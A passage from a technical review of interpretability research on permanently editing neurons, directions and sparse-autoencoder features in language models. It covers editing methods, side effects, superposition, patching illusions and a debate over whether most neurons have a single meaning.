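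ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found a similar result with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could be made to store a fact even if only some already do.

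They still think tracing is useful for answering a different question, which is where the information is during a run. It also helped show that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit. They caution that they tested only short English facts, two models and whole layers.

An experiment with MINT suggests that the location of a repair may matter more for how well it generalizes to related samples than for whether it fixes the target error. When Gu and colleagues picked the candidate neurons at random, MINT still fixed its target errors consistently. But accuracy on related samples in CodeGen-2B rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 67.5 for the usual candidates. Hase and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested paraphrases of the facts they edited, so the advantage may be limited to neuron edits or to code.

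### Whether the neurons store knowledge

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited neurons held the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. The search found one neuron in BERT for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "two" and "several", which the search had not used.

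Zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but can go with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons track which words often occur together rather than store grammatical rules or facts. Zeroing also had a weak effect, changing the model's choice between the right and wrong determiner in at most 5.2% of cases.

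Factual edits through knowledge neurons were also unreliable. In T5-XL, an encoder-decoder, they changed the answer as intended in 22.5% of cases on one set of facts and 47.9% on another, according to figures that Niu and colleagues cite from Yao and colleagues (2023). In GPT-J, the rates were 11.3% and 1.7%.

ROME does far better on the edited prompt, usually with over 96% success, but its edits are shallow. After Niu and colleagues changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they edited it to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

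Results in the original paper partly address this. Dai and colleagues found that the neurons for Ireland's capital were highly active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but had slightly negative activation on a text that praised Dublin as Ireland's "famed city". If the neurons only tracked the pair "Ireland" and "Dublin", both texts should have activated them. However, the first text also contains the word "capital", so the neurons could be responding to a familiar phrase. Testing texts that imply the fact without using that word would help show whether the neurons respond to the fact or the phrase.

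The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. Dai and colleagues measured whether the neurons affect how strongly BERT expresses a fact, and described their permanent edits as a proof of concept. Niu and colleagues set a much higher standard, expecting knowledge to hold when a word is replaced with a synonym or the sentence is reversed. They also reject the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that understanding a model may not help to change it. They think the edits fail because they ignore attention and the rest of the network, and that a fuller account of the model would lead to better edits.

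### Tests of a permanent edit

Anyone who relies on an edited model needs to know more than whether it answers the edited prompt correctly. For example, an edit might change the model's answer about where the engineer Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to Harvard.

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The model answers "Harvard" to the original question |
| Generality | It gives the same answer when the question is rephrased |
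| Portability | It places his studies in Boston and no longer in Dublin |
| Locality | Its answers about other people stay the same |
| Durability | All this still holds after many further edits |

For reliability, Hase and colleagues measure how much of the possible gain in probability an edit achieves. If the new answer's probability is $p$ before the edit and $p^*$ after it, the score is

$$\frac{p^* - p}{1 - p}.$$

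A rise from 0.02 to 0.51 gives a score of 0.5. The same score on rephrased prompts measures generality. Portability is usually much harder to achieve than generality. Yao and colleagues found rates of about 50% for portability and 90% for generality.

Some run-time experiments are also relevant to these tests, because zeroing a neuron at every token has exactly the same effect as permanently zeroing its output vector. For example, in 2025 Nie and colleagues zeroed 100 chosen neurons in Llama3-8B at run time, which corrected the answer language on new prompts with small losses on other tasks. If their edit covered the prompt as well as the answer, permanently zeroing those neurons' output vectors would give the same results.

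*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) found that the method that disturbed other knowledge least was also less effective at suppressing its target. Locality and effectiveness are only meaningful together, because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality. An edit can also be too narrow. Yavuz's 2026 patches, for example, had little effect on other two-step questions.

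The evidence is weakest on whether corrections last. With REVS, the combined score for removal and retention fell as the number of email or web addresses to remove grew, though it stayed stable for the invented social security numbers. Gu and colleagues show only three chosen examples of successive repairs with MINT. In one, the finished model wrote "path_to" where it had written "path/to" during the repair, so a later patch probably damaged a correct token. Even rare damage adds up. If each new edit had an independent 1% chance of undoing a given earlier one, only about 37% of the first edits would survive 100 more.

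### Choosing between a neuron edit and retraining

The closest comparison between neuron editing and retraining on good examples comes from Nie and colleagues. On average, their best neuron edit performed much worse than further multilingual training. Retraining is probably the better choice when plenty of good examples are available.

The case for neuron edits is stronger when there are only a few examples. Gu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on so little data makes a model memorise the examples and forget other things. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include fine-tuning. Ashuach and colleagues compared REVS with fine-tuning and REVS did better, but their fine-tuning taught the model to avoid certain tokens and gave it no corrected text to imitate.

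A permanent neuron edit is worth considering when the correction should apply to every input, the error is narrow, and waiting for retraining would cause problems. For example, it could suit a company that always wants the formal "Sie" in its German translations, provided that a few neurons control the choice. It is unsuitable for tense, because the right tense depends on the source verb. Facts with many consequences are also poor candidates, because current edits to a fact rarely update the model's output about what follows from it. Editing a neuron with several functions is also risky, because a permanent edit changes all of those functions.

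If the edit has a run-time equivalent, it is best to test that version first. The results carry over to the stored edit, apart from rounding, and a failed test leaves the weights unchanged. When storing the edit, the researcher should save the difference between the old and new weights. For one output vector in CodeLlama-7B, this difference is only 4,096 numbers, and subtracting it later removes that repair without affecting repairs to other neurons.

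## Side effects, and directions or learned features as alternatives

Editing one neuron can change several behaviours because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that was highly active on both lipstick and wild boars. Zeroing this neuron to make the classifier ignore lipstick could also make it worse at recognizing boars.

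### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. A feature here is any property of the input that the network uses, such as the topic of a text.

Suppose a network has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and must recognize three topics. Medical texts produce the activations (1, 0), sports texts (0, 1) and recipes (1, 1). The next layer computes a score for each topic:

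$$\text{medical} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \quad \text{sports} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \quad \text{recipe} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

Each text scores 1 for its own topic and 0 for the other two, so the network makes no mistakes even though neuron 1 is active on both medical texts and recipes. The table shows what the network recognizes after three attempts to remove the medical topic.

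| Edit | Medical text | Sports text | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | medical | sports | recipe |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | nothing | sports | sports |
| Remove the direction (1, −1) | nothing | nothing | recipe |
| Subtract the medical score times (1, 0) | nothing | sports | recipe |

Zeroing neuron 1 makes the network mistake recipes for sports. Removing a direction means subtracting the activations' component along it. Here, this moves both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), so the network can no longer recognize sports either. The last edit, which resembles an edit to a sparse autoencoder feature, has no side effects in this example because it applies only when the medical feature is present.

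No edit can fully separate the topics when they occur in the same text. An article about a sports injury should activate both the medical and the sports features, which gives (1, 1), so the network classifies it as a recipe. If 5% of texts are medical, 5% are about sports and the two are independent, this error affects 0.25% of texts. A network that didn't represent the medical topic would make mistakes on 5%. A network can therefore gain from sharing neurons between features that rarely occur together.

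How often neurons share features also depends on the model's design. Anthropic replaced the usual activation function in feed-forward layers with one called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, without a loss in performance. But the change may also have made some other features even harder to find.

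### Damage from very small edits

Removing a single part of a model can damage almost everything it does. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the decoder-only model Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity rose by about three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on standard tests fell to about the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points.

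The weight is one entry in the output vector $v_i$ of a neuron in an early feed-forward layer. Later layers depend on the very large value it produces in the residual stream. Restoring that value after removing the weight recovered only part of the lost performance, so the weight must also affect performance in other ways.

Zeroing the neuron would also remove the weight's effect. A group containing such a neuron will therefore seem necessary for any task a researcher tests, such as grammar or arithmetic. This is a reason to set aside neurons that matter on almost every input before ranking the rest, as Shilov and colleagues did with their always-on neurons.

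Edits that leave the text fluent can still have unexpected effects. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a language model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 (4.0%) were off-topic. These shares depend on the size of the push, since many of the neurons would disrupt the output if pushed hard enough. They also cover only one question, and a neuron that doesn't change this reply may still change replies to other questions.

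Measuring perplexity on ordinary text would immediately reveal the loss of a super weight. It would probably miss the effect of a neuron that changes only how the model describes itself, so it is also necessary to read some of the model's replies to unrelated questions.

### Editing a direction or a learned feature

If several neurons jointly represent a property, a researcher can edit the combination instead of the separate neurons. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the amount present in the activation vector $x$ is $c = x \cdot d$. To change it to $c'$, the researcher computes

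$$x' = x + (c' - c)\,d.$$

Many steering methods add the same multiple of $d$ for every input. The easiest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for one class from those for another. The Probeless ranking uses the same subtraction, but a direction keeps all the coordinates and their proportions.

A direction is a straight line, but a model may represent a quantity along a curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, gives an example from mountain car, a standard control problem about driving a car up a hill. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one car position to another, the output became garbled partway. Some lines also crossed the activations for a third position, and the car jumped there.

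A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a large set of directions without labels. It is a second network that takes the activation vector $x$ and computes feature activations $f$, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x = \sum_k f_k d_k + b_{\text{pre}} + e.$$

Here $g$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, $d_k$ is the direction that feature $k$ adds to the reconstruction, and $e$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features do not reconstruct. There are usually many more features than coordinates in $x$, so each feature in superposition can have its own unit.

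To remove feature $k$, the researcher can subtract $f_k d_k$ from $x$ and leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Suppose $x$ is (3, 1, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (2.8, 1.1, 1.6), and the feature has activation 2 and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting the feature from $x$ gives (1.8, 1, 0.4). Subtracting it from the reconstruction gives (1.6, 1.1, 0), which also discards the error of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). If the output then changes, the cause could be the missing feature or the missing error.

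Editing learned features can also have side effects or miss part of the intended behaviour. As an SAE gets larger, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, so editing one of them changes only part of the behaviour. A feature can also absorb part of another's role. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" might be inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already implies the first letter, so editing the first feature would miss that word. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* adds that each feature captures only part of a curved structure, so moving along the curve requires changing several features together.

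| | Neuron | Direction | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that one edit changes directly | One | Usually all coordinates of the vector | Usually all coordinates of the vector |
| Information the units leave out | None, if all neurons are included | Everything outside the direction | The reconstruction error |
| What it requires in advance | A ranking | Labelled or paired examples | Training another network, or finding one that exists for the chosen layer |
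| Common cause of side effects | The neuron has several functions | The two classes also differ in other ways | The feature also covers other properties |

The first row can make neuron edits look more selective than they are. Editing a neuron changes the residual stream along the neuron's output vector $v_i$, which normally changes every coordinate. The model learned this direction in training, and the neuron's normal activation on each input determines how much of $v_i$ it adds to the residual stream.

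### How well each unit steers

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several steering methods in *AxBench*, using the decoder-only models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to make the model include a given concept in its answer to an instruction. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The total was the harmonic mean of the three scores:

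$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a total of 1.5, but if any score is zero, the total is zero. A strong edit that forces the concept into a garbled answer therefore scores zero.

In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive at steering, and they did worse than differences between class averages at detecting whether a text contains a concept. AxBench did not test single neurons, so it doesn't show how they compare with directions or SAE features.

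The benchmark matched SAE features to concepts using descriptions of what activates them, which may partly explain the result for SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept from features that make the model write about it. Discarding features with little effect on the output improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Choosing neurons by probe accuracy has the same problem, because those neurons may respond to a concept without controlling the output.

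### An edit that uses an inactive pathway

A successful edit to a direction can also be misleading about how the model normally works. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example with three neurons. For an input $x$, the activations and output are

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first neuron carries the input, but the output doesn't use it. The second would affect the output strongly but is always zero, so only the third affects the output.

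Suppose the researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with its value from a run on $x = 5$. The patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$, which changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, as it would be for $x = 5$. The direction seems to carry the answer, although it doesn't include the third neuron. The patch takes information from the unused first neuron and writes it into the dormant second one.

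Patching the neurons one at a time avoids the mistake. Neuron 1 has no effect, neuron 2 is zero in both runs, and patching neuron 3 changes the output to 5.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. Patching this direction changed the answer, but patching the whole layer had little effect. The patch also lost most of its effect when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. They suggest that the same mechanism helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer where tracing finds little sign of it, as Hase and colleagues observed.

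In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of such an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so the proposed test would reject some of them. They attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

Neither side disputes the arithmetic of the small network, but they disagree about how often a direction that combines an ignored part with a usually inactive part is misleading, since a model may spread one variable over many neurons. A researcher who patches a direction can at least patch the whole layer too. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the layer has almost none, the edit to the direction may be using a pathway that is normally inactive.

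### Neuron circuits that match sparse autoencoders

Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with SAE features in their verb-agreement experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment used four sentence structures, the simplest of which was "The parents". The others put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or used a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like".

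Using activations inside the feed-forward layer, instead of the layer's output, gave the hundredfold reduction and closed much of the sparsity gap between neurons and SAE features. With integrated gradients, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. RelP closed the remaining gap, and its top 200 or so neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

The comparison was fair to SAEs in some respects. Arora and colleagues used publicly available SAEs with 32,768 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the residual stream, while each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons. They also counted the SAE's error as one unit when it mattered enough, which if anything favors the SAE, because an error contains thousands of numbers.

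Using activations inside the layer still had an advantage when the researchers chose neurons without paired sentences, with zero as the baseline. The method can therefore be used for behaviours where nobody knows how to write a matching pair. Additional experiments on two Gemma models supported the same conclusions.

The main test covers only subject-verb agreement. The SAEs worked on the layer's output, the attention output or the residual stream, not on the activations inside the feed-forward layer. An SAE trained on those activations might find an even smaller set of units. A small set also isn't necessarily interpretable, because sparsity measures only how many units the behaviour needs.

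A smaller group of neurons still leaves many connections to explain. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons and found that about 100,000 connections preserved more than 80% of the behaviour. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also count only up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%. They acknowledge as a limitation that no one could read through this many connections without help.

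They also note that studying neurons requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error, so researchers can use the same method at any stage of a model's training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found that learned features were only slightly easier to interpret than feed-forward neurons overall, and that neurons did better in some respects.

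### From city to capital with one neuron

Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering requires identifying the city's state and then that state's capital. Earlier work had traced these steps in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned features that replace the feed-forward layers.

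The groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found match the categories from that work, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as we would expect if these neurons represent Texas. The multiplier for each group could be anywhere between −4 and 4, so these results show the groups' effects at a favorable setting.

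The researchers tested a single neuron, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. It had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city.

In most of the questions, rescaling this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" in the example above. This supports the idea that the model works out the state internally and then maps it to a capital. The neuron came from analyzing the Dallas question, so most of the 50 questions also tested whether its role extends to new examples.

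The experiment measured only those three answers, so it doesn't show what else the neuron does. The neuron's description suggests that it might also affect ordinary statements about capitals. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that people could use such interventions to produce harmful outputs. Access to a model's neurons could also let people weaken safeguards that the model acquired in training.

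### Choosing neurons that work together

Most of the rankings so far score each neuron separately, but two neurons can have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two earlier neurons and both are 0. Raising either one to 1 leaves the later neuron at 0, but raising both to 1 gives 0.5. Editing one neuron at a time would therefore show no effect for either.

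Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, address this by choosing the neurons and the edit strengths together. Their method repeatedly revises both, so the choice of one neuron can depend on the effects of edits to other neurons. The neurons can be in different layers, and in attention heads as well as feed-forward layers.

In tests on 12 tasks with three instruction-tuned models, changing fewer than 0.1% of the neurons was enough to make a model perform a task. This worked better than adding a steering vector to all coordinates and often matched the effect of putting ten worked examples in the prompt.

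A steering vector shifts every activation in a fixed pattern, even where a larger or smaller change to one neuron would have a very different effect. The method of Ernst and colleagues adjusts each neuron separately, so it can use thresholds like the one in the example. This is a plausible reason for its advantage, although it may also simply have had more freedom to fit the task. Comparing it with an equally well-tuned set of random neurons would help to separate these explanations.

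The repeated search takes more computation than a single ranking. A group found this way is better evidence of how to control the output than of what the group normally does, because the search selects for any combination of changes that produces the desired output.

### The claim that most neurons have one meaning

The strongest recent case for neurons comes from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had earlier helped develop the view that neurons are polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers misread much of the evidence. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay, including its preliminary estimates for the decoder-only model Qwen3-32B. By these estimates, about 90% of what Cammarata calls neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

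A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. A neuron that activates positively for one thing and negatively for another can therefore count as two clean poles. Treating the poles separately is reasonable when describing the neuron, but zeroing the neuron affects both.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks it detects a V-shaped outline. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. The V-shape explanation is better than a list of objects because it predicts the neuron's response to images that weren't used in the original description.

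He calls the general pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

If this account is right, neuron edits still have side effects, but researchers can predict them more easily. Zeroing the "diy" neuron might change how the model handles all three strings. A researcher who knew how the strings were connected could test all three, while someone who knew only about "do it yourself" would probably miss the effect on other words with "iy".

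The evidence for the 90% estimate is still limited. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. The essay's demonstration, which involves *The Lion King* and 18 neurons, is too small to confirm an estimate about the whole model.

Earlier results are also hard to compare with newer ones because they use different standards. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Random sampling would make the new figure uncertain by only about four percentage points either way. But in 2023 a neuron counted only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of its variance. Better tools and a looser definition may both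 have contributed to the increase, and thezvi makes the same objection to comparing 1.7% with 90%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK, he told readers that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that a good description of each neuron may miss what neurons do in combination, since individually harmless meanings could contribute to a harmful plan.

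Part of the disagreement is about how to count meanings. For example, Liu and colleagues, who found several meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, count a neuron's response to causes and its response to prepositions as separate meanings. Cammarata might see these as variants of one function. The models also differ, and he expects neurons in larger models to be narrower. Having people predict a neuron's activation on new text from a single description would settle the matter better than counting meanings.

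Research on simpler networks gives his view some support. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained feed-forward networks on data with several clusters and found that a substantial fraction of the active neurons specialized in a single cluster, with many responding mostly to inputs from that cluster. This shows that ordinary training can produce neurons with one role. However, language doesn't have clearly separated clusters, so the fraction may be very different in a language model.

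Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, partly to develop its core product, as Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports. That interest makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. Arora and colleagues work at Stanford and at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that also builds interpretability tools.

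Cammarata's estimates are mainly about what activates a neuron. The most useful test for interventions would be to edit the neurons he describes and check whether those with one main meaning have fewer side effects than the others.

### Comparing side effects at equal success

To choose between a neuron, a direction and an SAE feature for an edit, a researcher has to compare them at the same success rate. Suppose a neuron edit corrects 80% of the target outputs and changes 6% of unrelated ones, while a direction edit corrects 95% and changes 10%. These numbers don't show which is more specific, because the direction edit may just be stronger. If a weaker edit along the same direction also corrects 80% but changes 3% of unrelated outputs, the direction is the better choice.

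Almost all the language-model evidence in this comparison comes from decoder-only models. A good first test in an encoder-decoder would build on the experiment in which Bau and colleagues used one encoder neuron to change 67% of past-tense verbs to the present. A researcher could compute the difference between the average encoder states of past- and present-tense verbs, add just enough of it to change the same share of verbs, and count how many other words each method changes in the translations.
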